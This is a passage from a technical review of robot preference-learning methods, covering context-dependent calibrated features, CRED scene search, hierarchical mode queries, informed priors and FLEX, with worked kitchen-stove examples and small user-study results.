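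| Scene and what depended on context | Calibrated features, 5 answers | Best baseline, 5 answers | Calibrated features, 10 answers | Best baseline, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three features | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, stove distance only | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup, all three features | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
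| Utensil, stove distance only | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Utensil, all three features | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

After five answers, the gain ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 points across all nine cases with one context-dependent feature, and from 3.9 to 9.3 points when all three features depended on context. The largest gain, 14.9 points, was in the first row, and the preprint's abstract rounds it to "15%".

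The second experiment is fairer because it removes an advantage the method had in the first. In the first experiment, the feature that needed attention was already identified for the method, so all its questions could be about that feature, while the baselines had to find it from overall preferences. In the second, the method's accuracy in the block scene stayed at about 80%, but the best baseline, with three times as many earlier answers, rose from about 66% to 74%.

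An accuracy of 80% after five answers is good, considering how little information they contain. The 125 sets of weights include 98 distinct proportions, excluding the set in which every weight is zero, but five choices between two states can distinguish at most 32 possibilities.

The baselines differ from the method in both the kind of question and the structure of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. The baselines may also have been at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the settings for all the shared networks using the version with 50 sets of priorities, while the versions with 1, 10 or 25 sets usually performed best. But they also gave the baselines a more flexible final layer than their own method had, and reported the best version in each case.

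### What "ten times fewer" counts

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also state that their method needs a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. Their results support at least a factor of two, since in all 12 cases the calibrated features were more accurate after five answers than the best baseline was after ten.

The claim covers only the second stage. The 5 to 10 preference queries come after 100 or 300 earlier queries, as do the baselines' queries. Suppose learning a new set of priorities takes 50 answers with a baseline and 5 with the calibrated features. The totals below are for three context-dependent features.

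| Sets of priorities to learn | Total answers, calibrated features | Total answers, baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 350 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 350 | 800 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 800 | 5,300 | 6.6 |

Someone who buys a robot and teaches it one set of priorities would give 13% fewer answers. The reduction approaches tenfold only when the robot reuses the same calibrated features many times, for new tasks or for days when the person is in a hurry. Reusing the features across people depends on whether they agree about how context matters, and the 12 people in the researchers' study often disagreed.

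The method seems strongest when its calibrated features are reused. It did best when the program kept those features fixed while learning new priorities, which suggests that they had captured something general. The baselines eventually did better if the program kept adjusting the shared network. But they needed a new round of preliminary questions whenever a different feature depended on context, whereas the method used the same three calibrated features for every experiment in a scene.

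### What the accuracy scores can't reveal

All the test states came from the same 10,000 as the training states, and the stove, laptop and person were in the same places in every one. Because the stove never moves, the hand's position determines its distance from the stove, so a network that takes both as inputs could learn a spurious rule such as "stay on the left side of the table when the stove is hot" and still answer every test question correctly. If the owner then moved a portable burner to the left, a robot following this rule would keep its hand over it. Spurious rules of this kind ruined the rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

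Starting from a base feature may make this less likely, because the network receives the true distance as an input and doesn't have to compute it. The test doesn't show whether it does, but moving the stove in some of the test scenes would be an easy way to find out.

The researchers also judged the learned rewards only by how well they predicted choices and didn't have a robot act on them. The feeding robot's reward predicted new choices almost perfectly and still led to bad behavior, so a reward that predicts 80% of choices between random states might not produce a good path past a stove.

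### When priorities change with the context

The method assumes that context changes how much features matter but doesn't change the person's priorities. An emergency is a good test of this assumption. Suppose a pan on the far counter has caught fire, and the robot is bringing the lid, with a hot burner in between. On an ordinary day the person's reward is 4f + 2e, where f is the calibrated stove distance and e is directness, so the detour scores 4 and the direct path scores 2. During a fire, speed matters much more, so her reward might become 4f + 10e. The direct path now scores 10 and the detour still scores 4, so the robot should take the direct path, even at the risk of damaging its hand.

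The method keeps the weight on directness fixed, but a calibrated feature can reproduce the effect of changing it from 2 to 10. If calibrated directness runs from 0 to 1 during a fire and from 0.8 to 1 on an ordinary day, a fixed weight of 10 makes a direct path worth 10 points more than a detour during a fire and 2 points more otherwise. The same approach works for any weight that varies with context. Since each network takes the whole state as input, a single calibrated feature could in principle represent the entire reward.

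The separation of context from priorities comes from the questions, and the mathematics does not enforce it. Whether the robot learns the emergency rule depends on how the person answers questions such as whether a detour on an ordinary day respects the need for speed better than a slightly indirect path during a fire. If she thinks about how much speed matters in each case, she may say yes, and the program can learn the range from 0.8 to 1. If she takes the question literally, she will say that the detour is slower. Calibrated directness will then be the same in both contexts, and one weight has to cover both.

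In that case, fixed weights cause the same averaging problem as before. If 10% of the preference queries about a hot burner show a fire, she picks the detour in 79% of them overall. The learned advantage of the detour is about +1.3, so the robot takes the detour even when the pan is on fire. The engineer could make the weights depend on whether there is an emergency, but this would require a second set of preference queries.

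Asking about speed is also harder in practice because a frozen scene doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. The person would have to compare short motions, or the state would have to include speed. The six features in the simulated scenes all concern position or orientation.

The simulations can't settle how common such cases are, because every simulated user had fixed weights on calibrated features, as the method assumes. The results show how efficiently the method learns when that assumption holds, but not whether people's preferences fit it. The stove example makes the assumption look more natural than it may be in a busy kitchen.

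### Features that nobody has named

Before the program can ask how well a robot respects a feature, an engineer has to name the feature and write a formula for it. This is easy for distance from the stove but harder for the clumsiness that volunteers marked down in *Residual Reward Models*. If the engineer forgets to include a feature for the laptop, no contextual feature query will cover it, however many the person answers.

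Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs base features that people can interpret, and suggest that language models could supply some of them. They have in mind the approach in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), where a language model writes code that computes reward features from the raw state. The robot still has to work out which features matter, and this is hard because people often can't specify everything they want in a few demonstrations.

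A robot could also discover a missing feature from its mistakes. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, the user steps in when the robot makes a mistake, and the robot learns a new feature that explains the failure and changes its behavior. In a study in which 48 people watched a robot attempt household tasks, adding features this way improved both the robot's performance and people's ratings of the system, such as how much work it was to use. The learned feature is meant to be understandable to people, so a program could then ask contextual feature queries about it. But the robot has to make a mistake in front of the user before it learns the feature, which could be dangerous if the mistake involves a hot burner.

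Contexts need less preparation than features because the engineer doesn't have to list the conditions under which stove distance matters. The network can find them if the state includes heat. In the simulations, each feature depended on exactly one context value. The researchers note that the method also works in principle when several context values matter together, as with a cup of cooking oil near a flame, but they didn't test this.

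### Comparisons give order without spacing

A contextual feature query asks which state is better, not by how much. Suppose the true values of three states are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the network assigns them 0, 0.3 and 1. A person who makes no mistakes would give the same answers under both sets of values, so those answers can't correct the network.

The error matters in the second stage, where the program adds features together. Let stove distance and laptop distance have equal weights:

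| | Stove feature, true | Stove feature, learned | Laptop feature | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| State B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The person prefers A, but the robot picks B. A lower weight on stove distance would fix this comparison, but it would also shrink the gap between 0 and 1, which was right before, so no single weight can correct the feature's wrong spacing.

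People make more mistakes when two states are close, so mistakes provide some information about spacing. But the simulated users were so consistent that they made many mistakes only on near-ties. The learned features never matched the true ones exactly, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give the lack of spacing information as one reason. The network came closer on smooth functions, such as those for cup tilt and laptop distance, than on the one for distance to the person. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 answers per feature, so the researchers stopped there.

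### Why the robot still avoided a cold stove

Besides the failure to learn that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues saw the same mistake with distance from the laptop when the cup was empty.

The researchers blame the random pairs. In the formula for the stove, the true value directly above the burner is 1 when the heat is exactly 0, but it drops to 0 as soon as the heat reaches 0.001. The researchers drew heat at random from between 0 and 1, so it was almost never exactly 0, and the training answers contained no example of a stove that was off. The network correctly learned from nearly cold stoves that the hand should keep some distance, and it applied the same rule when the heat was 0.

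The weighted block supports this explanation. A heavy block should stay close to the table, but for blocks that weigh less than about 0.18, the formula gives every height a value of 1. About 18% of random states have a block that light, so about three in 100 random questions compare two such states, and the simulated user answers "equal" to each. The network learned well that height is irrelevant across this range of weights, and gave similar values at every height when the robot carried nothing. It failed where a feature was irrelevant at only a single point in the range of contexts.

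If this is right, neither asking more random questions nor choosing better pairs from the same 10,000 states would help, because none of those states has the stove off. The engineer would have to add such states deliberately. In their study with people, the researchers used eight evenly spaced stove temperatures, including off, and didn't see the failure.

This hardly affects the reported accuracy. The test states also had random temperatures, so the 80.2% score for the stove feature in the block scene does not measure accuracy on a cold stove.

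A full cup caused a different problem. With a full cup, the true laptop feature is 0 at most distances and rises only near the edge of the robot's reach, but the network gave low values almost everywhere, including much of that edge. In this case, the pool does contain informative states. If distances were spread evenly, about 1.4% of states would combine a nearly full cup with a distance large enough to matter, or roughly three of the 200 states in 100 random questions. A program that chose its questions could show the person many more of these states.

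## Choosing the situation and the feature to ask about

A program that picks questions from a fixed pool can't ask about a situation the pool doesn't contain, such as the cold stove, which was missing from the calibrated-feature simulations. One solution is to let the program build the scene as well as the question.

### Building the scene along with the question

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, does this for comparisons of two trajectories. It starts from the usual belief about the weights in a fixed-weight reward and runs two nested searches.

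The inner search takes a scene as given and looks for the best question in it:

1. Draw a random sample of sets of weights from the belief.
2. Keep a smaller group of sets that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. For each set in the group, plan the trajectory that would be best if those were the person's true weights.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.

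In the kitchen example, planning with a clearance weight of 4 produces the detour, and planning with a weight of 0 produces the direct path. A question comparing these two paths provides 0.47 bits of information. A pool of random motions may contain neither path, because most random reaches are clumsy and differ slightly in every feature.

The outer search chooses the scene, which the program describes with a few adjustable numbers, such as the positions of the objects on a table. Finding the best question in a scene means running the whole inner search, so the program can't afford to try many scenes. It uses *Bayesian optimization*, a standard method for finding the maximum of a function that is slow to evaluate:

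1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scenes tried so far and the information gain found in each. For any untried scene, this gives a predicted gain μ and an uncertainty σ.
2. Try the scene with the highest μ + κσ. A larger κ makes the program favor scenes it is unsure about over scenes it already expects to be good.
3. Run the inner search in that scene and record the result.
4. After a set number of scenes, show the person the best pair found in any of them.

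Changing the scene can help even when context plays no role. Suppose a laptop and a phone lie side by side on the table. Any path over one also goes over the other, so the person's answers reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the program moves the phone to the far end of the table, it can offer one path over the laptop and another over the phone.

### Results with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks.

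| Task | Features in the reward | What the program could change |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a lunar module | Vertical speed, horizontal position | Wind power |
| Carrying coffee across a table | How often the arm hovers over each object, path length | Positions of the objects |
| Delivering food through city streets | Path length, share of each type of ground | Surfaces of the roads on the shortest route |

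The table has too many possible layouts to search directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to summarize each layout in 20 numbers, and the program searched over those summaries.

Each task had ten simulated users with very different weights. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and the learned reward over a grid of feature values. The final average correlations were 0.998 for the lunar lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the deliveries. The program passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the table. Tung and colleagues give about 16 questions for the deliveries, which is probably where the curve leveled off, since the final average was below 0.95.

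Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two other methods. The first picked questions by information gain from a pool of random motions in a single scene. The second planned the best motion for the average of its belief about the weights, then added random deviations to get another option. The second method stalled at a correlation of about 0.6 and found few informative questions after the first eight. Tung and colleagues blame the fixed scene, but the method did about as badly with random scenes, so its reliance on one guess about the weights is probably the bigger problem. Two options that come from the same guess won't differ much in what they imply about the person.

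The researchers tested whether both searches were necessary by removing each in turn. Without the outer search, the program planned for several candidate rewards but stayed in one scene. When they removed the inner search instead, it still chose the scene but planned for only one guess at the reward. In all three tasks, both versions either learned more slowly or ended up less accurate than the full method.

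They also replaced the outer search with randomly drawn scenes, trying as many scenes as the full method did. The full method beat every version with random scenes except one, which did no worse on the delivery task by showing random motions in random scenes. These motions didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of feature values. For example, a route through a park can reveal a lot about how someone feels about grass even if the robot never delivers the food. However, people found such routes harder to interpret, a problem that tests with simulated users could not detect.

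The main drawback is the amount of computation required. If the program tries 20 scenes with 10 candidate rewards in each, it has to plan 200 trajectories to ask one question. For the lunar lander, planning a trajectory means training a policy by reinforcement learning. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating scenes in parallel and approximating the information gain.

### What the search would do with a stove dial

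All the simulated users had fixed weights, as the method assumes, so the high correlations aren't evidence of how well the method handles features that matter only sometimes. Suppose stove heat, h, is one of the settings the program can change. With fixed weights, heat doesn't affect the information gain, so the outer search wouldn't favor any temperature.

The search becomes useful once an engineer adds the product of heat and distance to the reward. The table gives the information gain, in bits, from asking the person to choose between far and near. In each column, the robot has two equally likely candidates, and the weight on directness is 2. Where distance matters, its weight is 4, or 4h if its effect depends on heat.

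| Stove heat | Distance matters always or never | Distance matters never or only with heat | Distance matters always or only with heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The search would turn the stove up to full heat if the robot has to find out whether the person ever cares about distance, and turn it off if the robot has to find out whether she still cares when there is no heat. Drawing the heat at random would give about 0.17 bits per question on average in the last two columns, a little over a third of what the best setting gives. A search can also try a heat of exactly 0, which random draws almost never produce.

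Both trajectories in a CRED question take place in the same scene, so the answers still couldn't reveal the weight on heat itself.

### Asking about changes of mode

Calibrated features work best when a person's priorities stay the same, but priorities may change, for example when a pan catches fire. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, by Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, allows for such changes, and Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the method more fully.

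In one example, another car merges aggressively in front of the person's car. When asked to compare two short clips, she prefers to slow down and let the other car in. But slowing down frustrates her, and when later asked about a similar situation, she prefers to close the gap. A model with one set of weights has to treat one of these answers as a mistake.

Bıyık's model gives the person several *modes*, such as calm and rushed, each with its own weights. It also includes a rule for switching between them. With two modes, the chance that she is in the rushed mode after watching a clip is

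P(rushed) = 1 / [1 + exp(−s)]

where s is a weighted sum of the clip's features. A clip in which another driver cuts in might raise s. The program has to learn the weights in this sum as well as the weights for each mode. The full model also lets the engineer rule out certain switches, such as a jump from defensive to aggressive driving without a neutral mode in between. In the version that Bıyık tested, any switch is possible and the mode depends only on the last clip.

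To learn the rule, the program has to see how an experience affects the next choice. It therefore asks *hierarchical queries*, which have three parts:

1. The person watches one clip, which sets her mode. She doesn't have to answer anything.
2. She chooses between two continuations of that clip.
3. She chooses between two continuations of the one she picked.

The program can't observe her mode, so it allows for both:

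P(answer) = P(calm) × P(answer if calm) + P(rushed) × P(answer if rushed)

This model can represent a feature that matters only in some contexts. In the kitchen, suppose the person has a cautious mode with reward 4d + 2e and a relaxed mode with reward 2e, where d is distance from the stove and e is directness. Suppose also that a clip of a hot stove puts her in the cautious mode with probability 0.88, and a clip of a cold stove does so with probability 0.12. She then picks far over near with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79, after the hot stove and 0.21 after the cold one.

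However, the model is better suited to changes in mood than to changes in context, such as whether a stove is hot. Her mode depends on the previous clip, so if someone has only just lit the burner, the model responds one clip late. For a warm stove, it predicts that she is fully cautious on some occasions and not cautious at all on others, when she may be moderately careful every time. Heat also still has to be one of the clip's features.

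The names of the modes are arbitrary, so every explanation of her answers has an equivalent one with the two modes swapped. If the program averaged over both explanations, it could not tell the modes apart. Bıyık rules out the swapped versions by requiring the first feature in the list to favor mode 1 in the switching rule.

Bıyık tested the method in a driving simulator with two modes and five features: speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the road's edges, the lane centers and other cars. The program therefore had 15 weights to learn, five for each mode and five for the switching rule. It used volume removal to choose from 10,000 random hierarchical queries. Bıyık notes that information gain would avoid the flaws of volume removal.

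With simulated users who always gave the more probable answer, the program learned about one of the two modes faster when it chose its questions than when it asked random ones. With noisier users, it still learned the weights for both modes, and it learned faster about the mode a user was in more often. It needed more questions to learn the switching rule.

In the kitchen example, suppose the robot already knows the weights for both modes, and two candidate rules make opposite predictions about which mode a hot stove triggers, each giving its predicted mode a probability of 0.88. Observing the user's mode once would give the robot 0.47 bits about the rule. But the robot sees only her choice, which is a noisy sign of her mode, so it gets 0.26 bits. For a stove, the switching rule determines when distance matters, so the robot would learn that condition last.

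Bıyık also ran a study with ten people to see whether their preferences switch. The program learned nearly the same weights for both modes, and for each person, the average rewards the two modes gave to the same drives differed by only 6–12%. People sometimes preferred the drive for one mode and sometimes the drive for the other, but their choice didn't depend significantly on the mode they were supposed to be in. Bıyık calls the result inconclusive and suggests the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

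### Finding what earlier teaching left unclear

CRED and hierarchical queries start with no information about the person. A household robot will often have a few demonstrations, and these can show which features it still has to ask about.

In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but passes the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much else to think about. The demonstrations don't show which, because the paper's model multiplies each feature's weight by the attention she gave it, so a weight of zero and an attention of zero produce exactly the same behavior. An *underspecified feature* is one that matters but that her teaching left unclear.

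The robot can at least detect which features might be underspecified, because people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and removes features that are probably irrelevant.
2. The program calculates how much each remaining feature varied across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variance with two reference distributions, one for people who attend to the feature and one for people who ignore it. The researchers build these in advance by simulating robots with many different rewards.
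4. It combines this evidence with a prior and picks the most probable set of underspecified features.

The reference distributions are needed because a spread of 10 centimeters may be large for height above the table but normal for distance from a person. Suppose the prior probability that the person ignored the laptop is 30%, and the observed variance in laptop distance is five times as probable if she ignored it as if she attended to it. The posterior probability that she ignored it is then 68%. Removing irrelevant features first keeps the search small, because four features form 16 possible sets and eight form 256.

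The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. It learns the reward from the new demonstrations for those features and from the old ones for the rest. The researchers tested this with a simulated person who gave ten initial demonstrations and up to five more. Whichever single feature the person had neglected, asking about the features the robot was unsure about led to a better reward than asking about randomly chosen ones. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, since demonstrations that were good in other ways tended to keep the cup low.

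This test could fail when a feature matters only in some contexts. Suppose the person gives ten careful demonstrations. In the five with a hot stove, she always keeps the hand at a distance of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the five with a cold stove, she takes the direct path, always at a distance of 0.3. The variance across all ten is 0.10, more than the average of 0.083 for distances drawn uniformly at random. The program would conclude that she had paid no attention to the stove, although she had taught the rule perfectly. Calculating the variance separately for hot and cold stoves would avoid the mistake, but the engineer would need to suspect already that heat was the context.

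### A prior that directs the questions

Asking for more demonstrations gives more work to someone who has already found the task hard. The same research group's *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the diagnosis to choose preference queries instead. The program sorts the features into three groups and builds a separate prior, called an *informed prior*, for each.

| Group of features | Prior on their weights |
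|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate and uncertainty from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Flat, so that no weight is favored |
| Irrelevant | Concentrated near zero |

To build the prior, the program summarizes the evidence from the demonstrations as a bell curve over all the weights, then edits the curve one group at a time. For irrelevant features, it asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters for the task. If seven of the ten answers are no, the prior holds that feature's weight near zero, 70% as strongly as the demonstrations hold a typical weight that they determine well.

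The flat part of the belief directs questions toward the underspecified features, because the program is now uncertain mainly about those. The ordinary method keeps the belief from the demonstrations for these features, which can put high probability on wrong values.

Suppose the demonstrations all passed close to a hot stove because the person was watching the cup. Her true weight on clearance from the stove is 4, but the robot assigns only 10% probability to that weight and 90% to a weight of 0. It can ask her to choose between a detour around the stove and the direct path past it.

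| | Belief from the demonstrations | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weight at the start | 10% | 50% |
| Information gain from the question, in bits | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the true weight after she picks the detour | 45% | 88% |
| Probability after she picks the detour again | 86% | 98% |

The misleading belief slows learning in two ways. It makes the question look less informative than it is, so the robot may ask something else first. The robot also needs two answers to reach roughly the same belief it would have reached after one answer with a flat prior.

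The researchers tested the prior in two simulated scenes. In one, an arm carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In the other, it carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, such as the distance to a banana. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, giving 20 combinations of neglected features across the two scenes. The researchers then used the true reward to score the 20 test trajectories that ranked highest under each learned reward.

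Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at her.

Several other versions help show where the gain came from. An unedited bell curve summarizing the demonstrations did worse than the standard method, so the edits must account for the improvement. Setting only the irrelevant weights near zero helped, but less than the full prior. The researchers conclude that much of the gain comes from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggested about underspecified features. Learning was also faster with the full prior than with a method that kept the old belief and only chose questions about those features.

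If the program wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, the prior discards a good estimate. In the coffee scene, this sometimes happened with height above the table, and the robot started out worse until the answers replaced the lost information.

The researchers also ran some of the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife past a stove and a cat. After ten questions, the standard method moved the knife closer to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected, while the informed prior kept it away from both. Few trajectories in the pool stayed clear of both, so few questions could teach the robot to balance the two. CRED would avoid this limit by planning such trajectories instead of relying on a random pool to contain them.

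The stove scene has no temperature setting, and the reward gives distance from the stove a single weight. Even with a flat prior on that weight, the model would still average the answers for hot and cold stoves. An engineer could add the product of heat and distance to the reward, with a flat prior on its weight, which would lead the program to vary the heat. But the diagnosis gives no indication that this term is missing. The relevance check could make the problem worse. If the task description mentions that the stove is off, a language model might reasonably label the stove irrelevant, and the robot would then start with a strong prior that distance from it never matters.

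### Why telling people where to look can backfire

*Asking Smarter Questions* also tests using the diagnosis to tell the person what to focus on. Before the questions, the robot explains that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks her to concentrate on that when she compares the trajectories. The simulated person follows this instruction perfectly, ignoring every other feature, and the program takes this into account when it interprets her answers.

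In a study with 12 people, the explanations improved the learned reward. In the simulations, they helped at first but often hindered learning later. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, performance with the informed prior and explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Explanations made little difference when the demonstrations had neglected two features. In every setting, the standard method leveled off at a lower performance with explanations than without them.

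The robot has to learn both the weight on the unclear feature and how that feature trades off against the others. A person who considers only the laptop gives no information about how much tilt she would accept to keep the cup away from it.

This gets worse because the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 on keeping the cup upright and 0.6 on distance from the laptop, which reach that limit exactly. The person taught the robot about tilt, so its estimates start near 0.8 for tilt and 0 for the laptop. Every answer then favors the path further from the laptop, and a larger laptop weight always makes such answers more probable. If the laptop weight climbs to 0.9, the tilt weight can be at most 0.44. The robot then gives distance from the laptop about twice as much weight as keeping the cup upright, although the person cares more about keeping the cup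 upright.

With two unclear features, the person still has to weigh one against the other, which may be why the decline didn't appear in that case. Another problem with the standard method is that her answers give no information about the irrelevant features, so any spurious weights from the demonstrations, such as a liking for bananas, remain.

The researchers suggest that the robot start by asking the person to consider only the laptop, then ask them to consider everything once it has learned more. They haven't tested when to make this change or whether it would confuse people. Contextual feature queries avoid the problem because the program learns the trade-offs separately, from overall preferences.

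### Adding a feature in words

All these methods need the relevant feature to be in the reward model already. If it isn't, the person can simply tell the robot about it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a program that uses a language model to turn a spoken or typed correction into changes to the robot's list of features. It makes up to three kinds of change, in this order:

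1. Add a feature that the correction mentions and the list lacks. The language model writes the code that computes it.
2. Generalize a feature that is too specific.
3. Remove features that no longer seem relevant.

For example, if the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the program adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens that feature to cover all electronic devices, and drops distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

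The researchers tested seven combinations of these changes in small grid worlds, including a kitchen where the robot had to avoid a hot stove and a hot kettle but could ignore the fridge. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on every combination. When a correction called for all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for an earlier method that only adds features and 0.78 for a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step.

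FLEX uses language to decide which features belong in the reward, but not how much each one matters. If the person says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX does not use the words "even further". The reward remains a weighted sum with fixed weights. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones.

The language model writes ordinary code, so it could in principle write a feature that equals distance when the stove is on and stays constant when it is off. A one-sentence correction such as "you only need to avoid the stove when it's hot" would then supply the missing product of heat and distance without an engineer. CRED could search over heat to find informative questions about this feature, and an informed prior could start out flat on the feature's weight. The kitchen task doesn't test this, because the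 robot only has to avoid appliances that are hot.

FLEX decides whether to remove a feature by checking if it is relevant in the current context. If the person says "don't worry about the stove, it's off", FLEX may delete distance from the stove altogether, and the robot would lack that feature the next time someone turns the stove on.

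## What people can answer, and how many answers are enough

Real people can get tired or misread a scene, and they may not have decided how far a robot's hand should stay from a warm stove until someone asks. A simulated user has none of these limits and answers from an exact reward. Researchers have tested calibrated features, CRED and the informed prior with people, in studies of 12, 25 and 12 participants respectively.

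### Teaching a robot one's own preferences

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to teach two features in the utensil scene. One was the hand's distance from the stove, where the context was the stove's heat. The other was the hand's distance from a person, where the context was the utensil's sharpness, from a spoon or spatula to a knife. Each participant answered 50 practice questions about a cup and a laptop, then 100 contextual feature queries per feature. The 250 questions and the evaluations took each participant 70 to 90 minutes.

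Before each round, the participant wrote a sentence or two about how she wanted heat or sharpness to affect the distance. For each pair of states on the screen, she then chose the one in which the robot would "better respect the feature of stove distance given its context", or answered "equal". She could switch between the two states and view them from different angles. According to the instructions, 100 questions would take 8 to 10 minutes, or about 5 to 6 seconds each.

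The words "given its context" matter because someone who took "respect stove distance" literally would always pick the state with the hand further from the stove, and the program would learn nothing about heat.

During a short break, the program trained three versions of the feature, using her first 25 answers, her first 50 and all 100. She then inspected these three and the uncalibrated base feature, without labels showing which was which. Each version appeared as a cloud of 5,000 points around the table, lighter where the feature's value was higher, and she could change the heat or the utensil with a slider. She rated each version on four seven-point items, such as whether the robot perceived her preferences accurately, for a total between 4 and 28. She also ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4.

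| Average over 12 people | Base feature | 25 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, stove distance | 13.7 | 18.3 | 22.58 | 22.58 |
| Rating, distance to person | 10.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Rating, both features | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Rank, stove distance | 3.08 | 3.08 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Rank, distance to person | 3.50 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 1.58 |

The number of answers had a strong effect (F(3,33) = 19.49, p < 0.001) in an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between versions with the variation among people. The two features did not differ significantly (p = 0.77), and extra answers did not help one significantly more than the other (p = 0.28). After a correction for multiple comparisons, all three trained versions beat the base feature, and 50 answers beat 25 (p < 0.05 in each case). The difference between 50 and 100 answers was not significant.

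The first 25 answers raised the average rating by 7.1 points, the next 25 by 2.9, and the last 50 by 0.4. For the stove, the last 50 answers left the rating unchanged and made the average rank slightly worse. The network may have learned most of what it could from the first 50 answers. But people may also have become less careful late in a round, or been unable to see small improvements in a point cloud. With 12 people and standard deviations of about four to five points, the study could easily have missed a real gain of one or two rating points.

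The researchers also tried only three numbers, including fifty, so 35 or 40 answers might have worked as well. The program drew its pairs at random, and better-chosen pairs might lower the number further. One in eight stove temperatures was "off", so about 23 of 100 random pairs would include a cold stove, and only one or two would have one in both states.

The comparisons among the trained versions are a better test than the comparison with the base feature. The base feature ignores context, so its cloud stayed the same when the participant moved the slider. She had just spent ten minutes teaching the robot that heat matters, so she could probably tell which version had learned nothing.

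Even so, some people must have ranked the base feature fairly high for the stove, because its average rank equaled that of the version trained on 25 answers. One participant had said the hand should stay outside a fixed circle around the stove, and had not mentioned heat. The base feature, which ignores heat, is close to right for someone with that view.

Before seeing the first pair, participants read in the instructions that they would teach the robot how stove heat should affect the hand's distance, so they already knew which context to think about. The study therefore shows that people can teach a dependence they already have in mind, but not that contextual feature queries can prompt them to mention a condition they would otherwise have forgotten.

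The participants also completed only the first stage of the method and answered no preference queries, so the high accuracy after 5 or 10 such queries was measured only with simulated users.

### How much people differed

The sentences that participants wrote before each round show how much their preferences varied. For the stove, seven of the 12 gave roughly the same general rule, that the hand should stay further away when the stove is hotter. The other five each wanted something more specific:

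- As far as possible at the highest heat, a hand's length away at lower heat, and anywhere when the stove is off
- At least half the width of the countertop away if the stove is on at all
- Outside a fixed circle around the stove
- Far enough away that the robot wouldn't feel the heat, with no preference beyond that
- Further away as the heat rises, except when the robot is holding a spatula

For distance to the person, six people gave the general rule that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are about equally sharp. The remaining four gave their own versions, such as a personal zone that no utensil may enter and that is larger for sharper utensils.

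Some of these preferences conflict. With the stove off, one user's trained feature had about the same value everywhere, while another's still kept the hand from moving directly above the burner. A robot that treats the stove as irrelevant when it is off would suit only the first user.

This limits how far a program can pool answers from several people. Suppose 12 people compare near and far hand positions beside a cold stove. Eleven say "equal" and one picks "far". The training loss for calibrated features gives each tie ten times the weight of a choice, so a network trained on all 12 answers would score "far" only about 0.02 higher than "near". It would predict that the person who picked "far" does so 50.5% of the time, though she always does. If the robot had been trained on her answers alone, it would have learned her preference.

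Pooling people's answers is safer for the general direction of a preference. None of the participants wanted the hand closer to a hotter stove or a sharper knife closer to the person. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that shared preferences could give a robot a starting point, which each person's own answers would then adjust. The robot should probably start with the more cautious version of a shared rule, because too much caution will at worst cause needless detours around a cold stove.

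The counts of seven and six are rough. One reviewer sorted the written descriptions by how specific they were, so the groups partly reflect how much detail people chose to write. Someone who wrote "the hotter the stove is the further away" may also have a distance beyond which she doesn't care. All the participants saw the same pairs, so a more direct measure would be how often two people gave the same answer to the same question.

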